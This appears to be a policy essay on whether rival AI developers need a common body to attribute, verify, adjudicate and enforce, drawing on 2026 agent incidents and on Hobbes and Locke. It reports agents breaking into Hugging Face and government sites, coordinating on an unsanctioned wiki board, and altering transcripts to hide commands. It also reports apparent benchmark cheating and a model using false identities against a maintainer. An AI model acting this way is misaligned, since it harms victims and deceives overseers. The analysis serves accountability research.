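# A common enforcement body for AI developers who cannot verify each other's conduct

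## What has to be decided, and the terms it needs

A common enforcement body for artificial intelligence would be an organisation outside the rival developers. It would have authority to establish what happened when an AI system does harm, check whether developers keep their agreed rules, decide disputes between them and enforce its decisions. No such body exists. The idea became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when several *frontier developers* (the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models) disclosed that their systems had acted against outsiders without permission. The worst known case was a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The systems involved were *agents*, which carry out a task through a series of their own actions, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue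 AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security vendor says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and that about half of these actions reached an outside party. His own tally of all such events is "most likely over 80".

In those accounts a developer admitted responsibility, but the case is harder when nobody does. For example, a firm might discover that an agent has broken into its systems, and the agent could have come from any of several developers. Each developer holds its own records, and none accepts another's word, since each gains if the blame falls elsewhere. If the developers work in rival countries, their governments have the same reason for doubt. Somebody has to find out whose agent it was, decide whether anyone broke a rule, and make sure the decision has consequences. The question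 is whether the rivals need a common body for this or can manage it among themselves.

The doubt has a technical cause, which is that nobody holds the whole record. The company that hosts the agent holds its trajectory, meaning the step-by-step log of what it did and why, while the victim holds the logs of who entered the damaged system, as the vendor's co-founder notes in TechRadar. A cloud provider or a foreign testing organisation may hold further pieces. An investigator cannot simply run the agent again, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, a difficulty that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a workshop of more than 400 specialists. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct cannot replace tool logs and network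 records either. An outsider who wants to match the victim's records with the developer's therefore needs the developer to hand over its records, complete and unaltered.

### Attribution, verification, adjudication and enforcement

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. *Attribution* means establishing which system, operator and developer an incident came from. An *unverified attribution* is a claim about responsibility that only the claimant can check. *Verification* means checking whether a party is keeping an agreed rule, and it can continue when there are no incidents. *Adjudication* is a third party's ruling on whether anyone broke a rule and, if so, who. *Enforcement* means penalizing the rule-breaker or stopping its conduct.

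These are separate jobs, though people often speak of them as one. A hypothetical case shows the difference. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agreed that agents in training may reach the internet only through a monitored gateway. An agent then enters a shipping firm's booking system and cancels the bookings for two hundred containers.

Suppose first that the three have set up a body that can only attribute. It compares the firm's logs with the developers' records and announces that the agent was Birch's. Birch may still have fully complied with the agreement, since its gateway was in place and the agent found a flaw in it. If the body can only verify, its inspectors might visit all three training sites and find that Cedar has connected its machines directly to the internet. Cedar has broken the rule, but Cedar had nothing to do with the containers. A body that can only adjudicate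 does not inspect sites. It reads the files that the parties submit and decides whether a gateway with an unpatched flaw counts as "monitored", but Birch can ignore a ruling against it. Finally, enforcement could fall to a group of cloud providers that do not investigate or decide cases but have promised to suspend any developer the tribunal names.

Birch caused the harm here, but Cedar is the developer that certainly broke the rule, so a body that could only trace agents would have named Birch and missed Cedar. That result depends on how the three developers wrote their rule. If they had agreed that none of their agents may enter an outsider's system, tracing the agent to Birch would nearly settle the case against it. An enforcement body therefore needs mainly attribution to enforce rules about outcomes and mainly verification to enforce rules about precautions.

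A *common judge* is a third party whose rulings the rivals are bound to accept. The alternative is *self-help*, in which the injured party or its allies enforce the rules themselves, each acting on its own reading of the evidence. For example, Alder might block Birch's agents from its services, or the shipping firm's government might cancel its contracts with Birch. *Independent evaluators* are outside organisations that test or inspect a developer's models and practices. They can supply facts to a common judge or to a rival pursuing self-help, and they don't need the power to make rulings.

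Two probabilities describe how well any of these arrangements punishes. The *detection rate*, q, is the probability that a developer is punished if it breaks the rules. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that it is punished if it follows them. If the penalty costs a developer P, cheating raises its expected penalty from fP to qP, an increase of (q − f)P. Punishing innocent developers is unjust, and it also reduces this increase, which weakens their incentive to comply. With q at 0.6 and f at 0.1, a penalty of $100 million adds $50 million to the expected cost of cheating. If f is also 0.6, the penalty adds nothing, however large it is.

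### Which model acted, who ran it, and who answers for it

"It was Birch's agent" can mean that Birch built the model, that Birch was running it, or that Birch is legally responsible for it. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

Which model acted is a technical question, and even a firm answer may do little to identify who was running it, because thousands of customers can use the same model at once. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief has copied them, the developer may not know who is running it.

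Deciding who ran an agent means establishing who set its task and who supplied its credentials, tools and network access. The chief technology officer of a security company told Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that "autonomy always begins with something a human hands it". The organisation that operates an agent may not be the one that built it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unauthorised actions against real projects and people online. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused to accept it. According to Eurasia Review, the institute had deliberately left the agents' internet access open and switched off some of the providers' safeguards. Live Science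 names OpenAI and Anthropic as the makers of agents that misbehaved in the institute's cyber tests. In such a case, an American company built the model and a British government body operated the agent.

Legal responsibility is even harder to decide, because it can't be determined from a log. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending entered a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the Australian government. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had built and run the agent, but a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* thought a prosecution would be very difficult. He said an agent "has no legal personality", so it cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor, he explained, would have to prove intention or knowledge on the part of the person or company that deployed the agent, even if it did something its operator neither directed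 nor foresaw.

Governments can change that by redefining the offence. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* describes one option before the Australian government, a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable measures against the harm their models caused. A court would then examine the company's precautions, and its staff's intentions would matter much less. Legislation is not due before 2027. Until then, the same incident, traced with the same certainty, may make a company liable in one country but not in another. Where several companies contributed to the incident, Live Science reports that both the developer and the deployer could be liable.

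### Companies and the states with authority over them

The parties to any agreement are companies and states, and a state project that develops AI is both. Companies run the models, hold the logs and employ the people who know what happened. States can search premises, compel documents, levy fines and close businesses. Treaties bind states, so an international body that wants a company's training logs has to persuade the state where the company or its servers are located to order their release, or rely on the company's consent.

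Rival companies can, without involving a government, sign a contract that names an auditor and an arbitrator and sets penalties for breach. But if one company stops cooperating, the others have to ask a court to enforce the contract, and courts belong to states. Technical standards also need governments to enforce them. They can specify how an agent identifies itself and what records it must leave, but deciding who has to follow them, who inspects and what the penalty is for failure "remains the job of governments", according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

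In June 2026, the United States government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was worried about a reported way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. An auditor working under contract could only have recommended the suspension. Biometric Update reports that the order raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it, so the government had the power to stop a developer but lacked a trusted way of deciding when to use it.

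Applying rules through states is also difficult because the government with the most power over a developer is usually the one where it operates, and that government may want its own companies to win. A government whose citizens are harmed, as Australia's were, may have little power over the company. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. A dispute between an American and a Chinese company over whose agent did what would quickly become a dispute between their governments, and neither would accept the other's courts as impartial.

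### What counts as a control incident

Any body that rules on incidents needs to define them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives an official definition of one important class. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this set of ten voluntary practices on 16 October. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because a recent executive order requires it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term does not imply that the systems are unusually capable.

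They define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These measures are the ones the operator uses to set the limits of the task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

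The agencies compare this with the older notion of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into somebody's network unasked, but an agent also causes a control incident if it makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should have left alone. A control incident need not harm an outsider, so the category is much wider than "loss of control" in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), where the phrase covers failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

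The exclusions matter most for rivals who distrust each other. An attacker can hide commands in a web page for an agent to read and follow (a *prompt injection*), or can secretly train a model to misbehave on cue (a *backdoor*). NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count them as control incidents, or at least do not count the injection or backdoor as the primary cause of one. This distinction helps an engineer choose a repair, but it is hard for a judge to apply because the victim's logs may look the same whether Birch's agent strayed on its own, Birch's staff sent it, or Cedar planted a sentence for it to read. Telling these cases apart requires Birch's prompts, its training history and the agent's trajectory. A developer caught spying on a competitor would have a strong incentive to call the act uninstructed, and the competitor could not check the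 claim.

A second limitation is that the definition measures an agent against the limits its own operator set. A developer that sets few limits will have few control incidents, and an agent can break a rule that all the developers share without causing a control incident, if it does exactly what its operator ordered. The agencies wrote for organisations managing their own training and evaluation, and neither point is a fault for that use. A common body could use the same terms, but it would need limits that the developers had agreed on.

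The practices on evidence may be more useful to such a body than the definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they call on developers to preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints and rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them, and to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs. Developers should also have people verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident. The article, written by lawyers, predicts that courts will use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, even if they are voluntary. If that is right, developers will have a legal motive to keep the records that attribution depends on, though each developer will still keep its own records.

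### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body can inspect, judge or punish a frontier developer wherever it works. The binding rules are national or local. The European Union comes nearest to an exception, since its AI Act binds developers across its member states, but its authority covers only its own market. In the United States, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying its law to matter around the world. The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments, and the bills in Congress that would impose audits and incident reports are not yet law. *The Joint Commitment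 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes one voluntary document by the White House and leading companies as a path toward self-regulation. The signatories of a separately reported White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Abroad, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, but neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Biometric Update notes that it is still unsettled whether a body under a UN convention would have its own enforcement powers.

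These tasks build on one another. The first is to examine how investigators traced the incidents of 2026, which shows how much rivals can already establish without a common body. The second is to decide whether rivals need such a body. Hobbes, Locke and Kant each held that parties who judge their own cases need a common judge, while the theory of repeated games gives conditions under which rivals can hold each other to rules without one. Either way, someone must be able to trace an incident and check conduct between incidents, and the history of earlier international regimes shows what happened when states disputed a violation. These findings make it possible to decide how to rule and set penalties when the evidence leaves doubt, and what form the body should take. The last tasks are to work out who would join, since the states and companies whose membership matters most are also best able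 to stay out, and what would restrain the body once it had power over them.

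## How the incidents of 2026 were traced to their developers

### Hugging Face

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented incident of 2026, because the victim and the developer each investigated it. Agents broke into parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own. The law firm Steptoe notes that the company recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from its logs. The logs showed what the intruder had done, but no one publicly named a developer until five days after the announcement.

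In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day its staff contacted Hugging Face to have some exposed credentials replaced. After further investigation, they concluded that this was probably the intrusion Hugging Face had announced. They told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. The developer was identified a week after the attack ended, and no one disputed the identification because OpenAI had made it itself.

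OpenAI accepts that some of the signals it received could have triggered an earlier response. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the messages. A developer can evidently hold most of the records of an incident for weeks without realising what they show.

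### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI then let outsiders look at its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but the reviewers returned once because they had questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again because they had noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI responded with a fuller set of transcripts.

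OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The review left out the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. METR and Redwood had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The reviewers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

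By this time nobody doubted whose agents they were, so the review mainly checked the size and character of the attack. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report did not specify how many agents took part, but the company said METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

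An outsider has several reasons to be cautious about these findings. The reviewers' two main sources, the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, both came from OpenAI. The agents had also tried to tamper with the transcripts. In about 7% of those the reviewers evaluated, an agent had managed in places to make the record show a different command from the one it ran, although METR describes all of this tampering as small in scale. The three reviewers had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that the reviewers could not rule out lying by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. NIST and its partner agencies advise cross-checks by models from another family, which would address this weakness.

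Critics were more troubled by the terms. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who said that the reviewers' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they would want to stay on good terms with the company. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought a genuinely independent investigation was impossible on such terms. METR partly concedes the point. Its reviewers write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. Their account of that one week in July seems credible, especially as they kept asking for more data and got it. For events before and after that week, the public has OpenAI's own account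 and the work of CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged to validate its key findings.

### The German wiki

Hugging Face suspected an AI agent, but when a moderator of DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, noticed strange edits on 2 June, he or she cleaned them up as spam. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents began posting there on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, mostly to share answers to timed research tasks. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst at the start of July.

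Outside researchers found all this in late August. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, of the Nightingale Collective, had gone looking for AI agents on the open internet after the Hugging Face attack. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent could write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September, fifteen weeks after the first posts on the wiki.

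The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so their case was circumstantial. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that public server logs led to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue is strong alone, because anyone can choose a username and many companies rent servers from Azure. The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI addresses visited the wiki. They took this to mean that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. A prankster or a rival could have faked the names, but would have had more trouble making the edits stop right after those visits.

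OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the swarm for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but did not say when it learned of the wiki. If the researchers are right about why the edits stopped, someone at OpenAI may have known by late June, more than ten weeks before the public did.

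One public authority may also have known. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. Without the date, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

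### From one confirmed case to others

OpenAI's admission gave investigators a confirmed sample to compare with other traces. Volunteers soon found more sites. Reuters reported that some searched for strings of data that agents had left on the German wiki and found identical strings elsewhere from around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. The investigators' counts differed, and Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number of sites above ten. Fortune (2026) reported twelve more sites and said researchers believed these agents belonged to a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

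Transluce, a San Francisco research lab, and its collaborators took the same approach further. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security problems, which agents had apparently been using to fetch data. The records contained apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack three data providers. Cable and colleagues linked two of these attempts to the DseWiki swarm based on shared targets, tactics and timing: one against Data USA, a public statistics site, on 28 May, and one against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. They did not directly link the third, against the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, to the swarm. They warn that the public records are incomplete, so they cannot rule out successful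 attempts by other routes.

The evidence was more direct in a case they published a week later. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude attempt to get past the site's filters. This time the researchers used records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent their requests. The data matched a question about school counsellors and bullying in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark for web research. Google made the benchmark, so this match alone might have led an investigator to suspect the wrong company. But more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these tagged requests, 99.6% used the settings needed to answer that one question, so whoever wrote the tags was very probably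 doing the task.

On 25 September, a hundred days after the attempt on the Education Department, Transluce told the department about it. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and Census Bureau data among them, and reports the attempt on the department as Transluce's finding.

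### Library and Archives Canada

The Canadian case began with the same archive. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. The requests concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried attack payloads in place of ordinary queries. Cable and colleagues "do not confidently attribute" these attempts to OpenAI, but they note three similarities to activity from the same period that they had attributed to the company: the use of Arquivo.pt, the search for obscure facts and the probing for weaknesses.

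Their caution is reasonable because none of the three resemblances is unique to one developer. Any agent looking for an obscure fact might come across a free public archive, and rival developers train their agents on similar tasks. The archive also makes the victim's records less useful, since a site that receives a request through an intermediary normally logs the intermediary's address.

Transluce informed the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first requests. The next day, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it knew of possible suspicious activity by AI agents but had no indication of a breach. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and in contact with Canadian officials. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* adds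 that OpenAI acknowledged only that its models had tried to reach publicly available information on Canadian government sites. It did not acknowledge the 13 payloads, and AP's timeline of 24 October still recorded no confirmation.

To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the 899 requests with what each developer's agents were doing on those two days. OpenAI can do this for its own agents. If it reported a match, most people would believe it, since a company has little to gain from a false confession. If it found none, Canada would have to take OpenAI's word for it, or ask the other developers to search their own records and trust their answers. Canada could leave the question open because it had suffered no apparent damage. After a serious attack, it would have had to either accuse a company based on a resemblance or drop the matter.

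### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Attribution can also come late, even when it is certain. The OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but the public learned of it only on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI acknowledged its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government said the agent had reached no personal information. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident. Judging that complaint requires knowing when OpenAI discovered the breach, and the evidence for that is in OpenAI's own files.

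A minor incident in Philadelphia might never have come out if Anthropic had not disclosed it on 9 October. On 18 July the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, submitted a form on a police website claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. The police had no evident reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it, and so no reason to start an inquiry.

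### When an outside evaluator runs the test

When one organisation tests several developers' models, it is much easier to tell whose model acted, because the organisation knows which model it started in each run. Irregular, a start-up, was running cybersecurity tests on models from Anthropic, Meta and Google when the models broke into real companies' systems.

According to AP's timeline, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, which it contacted but did not publicly name. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models and blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing. A spokesperson for Irregular said this was the same test-environment issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. On 18 September, after inquiries from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three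 companies in May.

Irregular could therefore connect episodes that each developer saw only in part. But the developers informed the public one at a time, over seven weeks, and Google did so only because a newspaper asked. A shared evaluator can solve the technical problem of attribution while its clients still decide when to disclose incidents. Outsiders also had little chance to check Anthropic's account, because they did not know which three organisations to ask.

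The UK's AI Security Institute, which had no such clients to wait for, had published an incident report by 5 August, when Willison (2026) quoted from it. According to the report, the institute's agents took 19 unauthorised actions between 25 and 28 July. Risky Bulletin reports that Anthropic's Mythos took 17 of them and OpenAI's Sol took two, and that both companies confirmed their models' involvement.

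Anthropic's internal review, published on 23 October, confirmed that Mythos 5 was the model that had used false identities against a software maintainer. Anthropic added that the model was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after the company told it that it was engaging real people. This is perhaps the most firmly attributed incident of 2026. The government institute that ran the models and the company that built one of them gave accounts that agree on whose model it was. The institute was also reporting a failure in its own test, so it had no obvious motive to make the episode look worse than it was.

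### Who made each attribution

The table groups the cases by who first identified the developer. The last column lists any other parties with evidence for checking the identification.

| Attribution by | Incident | When it happened | When the public learned whose model it was | Who else held evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own admission | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 21 July | Hugging Face; METR and Redwood for part of OpenAI's records |
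| | Break-ins during Irregular's tests (Anthropic, Meta, Google) | Google's in May | 30 July, 5 August and 18 September | Irregular |
| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 24 September | The Australian government |
| | False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 9 October | The Philadelphia police, for the form itself |
| Outsiders | DseWiki (OpenAI, which confirmed it) | 24 May to early July | 4 September | Anyone, from public edits and logs |
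| | UK AI Security Institute's tests (Anthropic and OpenAI, which confirmed them) | 25–28 July | By 5 August | Both developers |
| | Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (linked to OpenAI, which acknowledged infiltrating Australian government sites) | 28 May; 20–21 June | 23 September | Anyone, from public scan records |
| | US Department of Education (apparently OpenAI) | 17 June | 25 September | Anyone, from the public archive |
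| Nobody | Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Unresolved | Anyone, from the public archive |
| | University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link | Anyone, from public scan records |

Only two of these attributions, those for Hugging Face and the British tests, came within about a week. In both cases, someone with detailed records was already investigating. Attribution generally took three months or more when the victim had noticed nothing or had mistaken the agents for spammers. Encouragingly, outsiders without privileged access identified a developer, but they relied on public traces that agents had left on wikis, scanners and archives. Agents that break into a private network may leave no public traces.

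The table cannot show how often tracing succeeds, because it includes only incidents that somebody recognised as the work of an AI agent and made public. Incidents that nobody could trace are the least likely to be included. The security vendor's tally in TechRadar lists more than 80 events, which suggests that the table omits many. Nobody can estimate the detection rate q from such a list, because nobody knows how many violations there were. OpenAI's prominence in the table does not show that its agents behave worse than others. After September, volunteers were searching for the strings and usernames that OpenAI's agents had left on the German wiki, so they found more incidents involving those agents.

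The cases also reveal little about deliberate concealment or rivalry between states. The agents on DseWiki used their developer's name in public, which a company or government that wanted to hide its part would presumably prevent. All four developers are American. None of them denied that an agent was its own, and whenever an incident was firmly attributed to a named company, that company eventually agreed or at least acknowledged similar conduct. The year's incidents therefore do not include the situation where rivals would most need a common body, when the evidence points to a developer and the developer says it was somebody else.

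## Arguments from Hobbes, Locke, Kant and their critics for a common judge

When evidence implicates a developer and the developer denies wrongdoing, someone has to decide who is right. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Immanuel Kant each concluded that people in the *state of nature*, where no government rules over them, need a common judge to settle their disputes. Hobbes argued that people without one live in fear of each other, Locke that they are biased when judging their own cases, and Kant that nobody may impose a private judgment on others. The difference matters when the facts are uncertain, because a judge who knows no more than the parties might solve one of these problems but not another.

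### Hobbes: distrust and unsafe promises

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), wrote in the wake of the English Civil War. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are nearly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies.
2. They compete for things they cannot share, and nobody can be sure what the others intend.
3. Some people enjoy conquest and will pursue it further than their own safety requires.
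4. Those who would happily live within modest limits therefore cannot survive for long on defence alone. Their safest course is to subdue others first.
5. Promises do not remove the danger, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will follow.
6. Only a power able to compel both sides can give that assurance, so people who want peace should set one up and submit their disputes to it.

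The fourth step is the surprising one, because Hobbes needs only some people to be aggressive, provided the rest cannot tell who they are.

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions online text), Hobbes argues that "any reasonable suspicion" voids a mutual promise in the state of nature. The suspicion must rest on something that has happened since the promise, but each party judges for itself whether its fear is justified. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar have agreed to keep their agents behind monitored gateways, and an agent that nobody can trace then breaks into Alder's network. Alder does not have to prove that Birch sent it, because a reasonable fear is enough to release Alder from the agreement. Once Alder starts preparing for the worst, Birch has a reason to fear Alder. The agreement could collapse even if everyone had kept it, so uncertainty about facts strengthens Hobbes's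 case here.

Hobbes's argument runs into trouble at the sixth step, where a power compels people to keep promises by punishing those who break them, because that power has to know who they are. Hobbes mostly assumes that his sovereign can find out. That is a fair assumption about a ruler who can search houses and summon witnesses, but rivals cannot do this to one another. An authority may start out knowing as little as the parties and learn more than they could, but only if it can compel evidence.

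Even then, the accused developer holds much of the evidence. Hobbes held that a promise to accuse oneself without assurance of pardon is invalid, and that unwilling testimony deserves no credit. Logs are harder to distort than testimony, but a developer can withhold or alter them. An enforcement body cannot expect much candour from Birch if it depends on Birch to hand over its own records and punishes Birch for whatever they show.

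Hobbes also answers an opponent he calls "the fool", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he benefits from doing so. Hobbes replies that nobody survives without allies, and allies will cast out a known promise-breaker. The fool can stay among them only through their mistakes, which he cannot reasonably count on. This argument holds without a sovereign when the other side has already kept its part of the bargain, and the theory of repeated games develops a similar idea. But the argument depends on breaches coming to light. A developer that has seen attribution take three months, or fail altogether, might reasonably expect others to make such mistakes.

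In chapter 17, Hobbes says that promises without the sword are "but words", and he doubts that an alliance can do the punishing. In a small group, a slight addition of strength to one side decides the outcome. The members of a large group get in each other's way if they follow their own judgments. An alliance against a common enemy also breaks up once some members see the enemy as a friend. If Alder, Cedar and two cloud providers each read the logs for themselves, they may disagree about Birch's guilt and never act together. A single ruling would help them act together even if each kept its own power to punish.

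Hobbes would have rejected that arrangement. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he says that it is "in vain" for a sovereign who gives up the army to keep the right to judge. This seems too strong, because a ruling can help parties who are willing to enforce it but disagree about when to do so. It will not help much against a party stronger than all of them.

### A conclusive ruling need not be correct

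Hobbes's judge settles disputes, but nothing guarantees that it settles them correctly. In chapter 5 of Leviathan, Hobbes compares the parties to people who disagree about a set of accounts. Neither side's reasoning is certain, and a sum isn't right just because many people agree on it. Hobbes doesn't claim that an arbitrator would be better at arithmetic, but he thinks the parties must accept the arbitrator's reason as "right reason" or else fight or leave the matter open.

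A ruling is *conclusive* if the parties must treat it as ending the dispute, and *correct* if it matches what happened and what the rule requires. Hobbes distinguishes the two in chapter 26 of *Leviathan*. The judge's sentence is law for the parties to the case, but any judge, including the sovereign, may err, and an error does not oblige the same judge or a later one to repeat it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the players can still say it was wrong, because the scorer is supposed to apply a rule.

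A tribunal meant to deter violations needs to be right much more often than one meant only to end quarrels. A coin toss could settle a dispute between Alder and Birch over one incident, provided that both accept the result. But if the tribunal decided every case by coin toss, and rivals accused Birch equally often whether or not it kept the rules, Birch would face the same chance of punishment either way. The penalty would not deter it from cheating, even though every dispute ended peacefully.

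In Hobbes's account, a common judge needs evidence from outside the dispute to settle what happened. Chapter 15 of Leviathan separates the question of whether someone did an act from the question of whether the act was unlawful. On the first question, the judge must believe neither party more than the other, and so needs at least one witness other than the parties. Otherwise the question stays open and the parties go back to force. Hobbes was willing to use lots to allocate goods that people can neither divide nor share, but he did not propose them for disputed facts. For AI developers, independent evaluators or cloud providers could be the witnesses.

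Hobbes also limits how the judge may use evidence. He writes in chapter 26 that judges who refuse to hear proof are unjust, even when their sentence is right. He imagines a judge who saw someone else commit the crime that witnesses blame on the defendant. This judge should ask for another judge and become a witness, because he should neither condemn an innocent person nor rule against the testimony. A body whose staff investigate an incident and then rule on it would mix roles that Hobbes kept separate.

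The higher the stakes, the less an enforcement body can rely on finality alone to get its rulings obeyed. Hobbes says that nobody can give up the right to resist force when their life is in danger. By the same reasoning, a company may pay a fine it considers mistaken, but a state will probably not obey a mistaken ruling that it believes threatens its survival.

### Locke: biased judges and unchecked rulers

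Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), begins from a milder picture. He thinks that reason reveals a law of nature, which forbids people to harm others in their life, health, liberty or possessions even where there is no government. His argument is about who applies it:

1. In the state of nature nobody is anyone else's superior, so everyone has the right to punish those who break this law.
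2. People favour themselves and their friends. They punish too harshly when they are the victims and take too little trouble when the victims are strangers.
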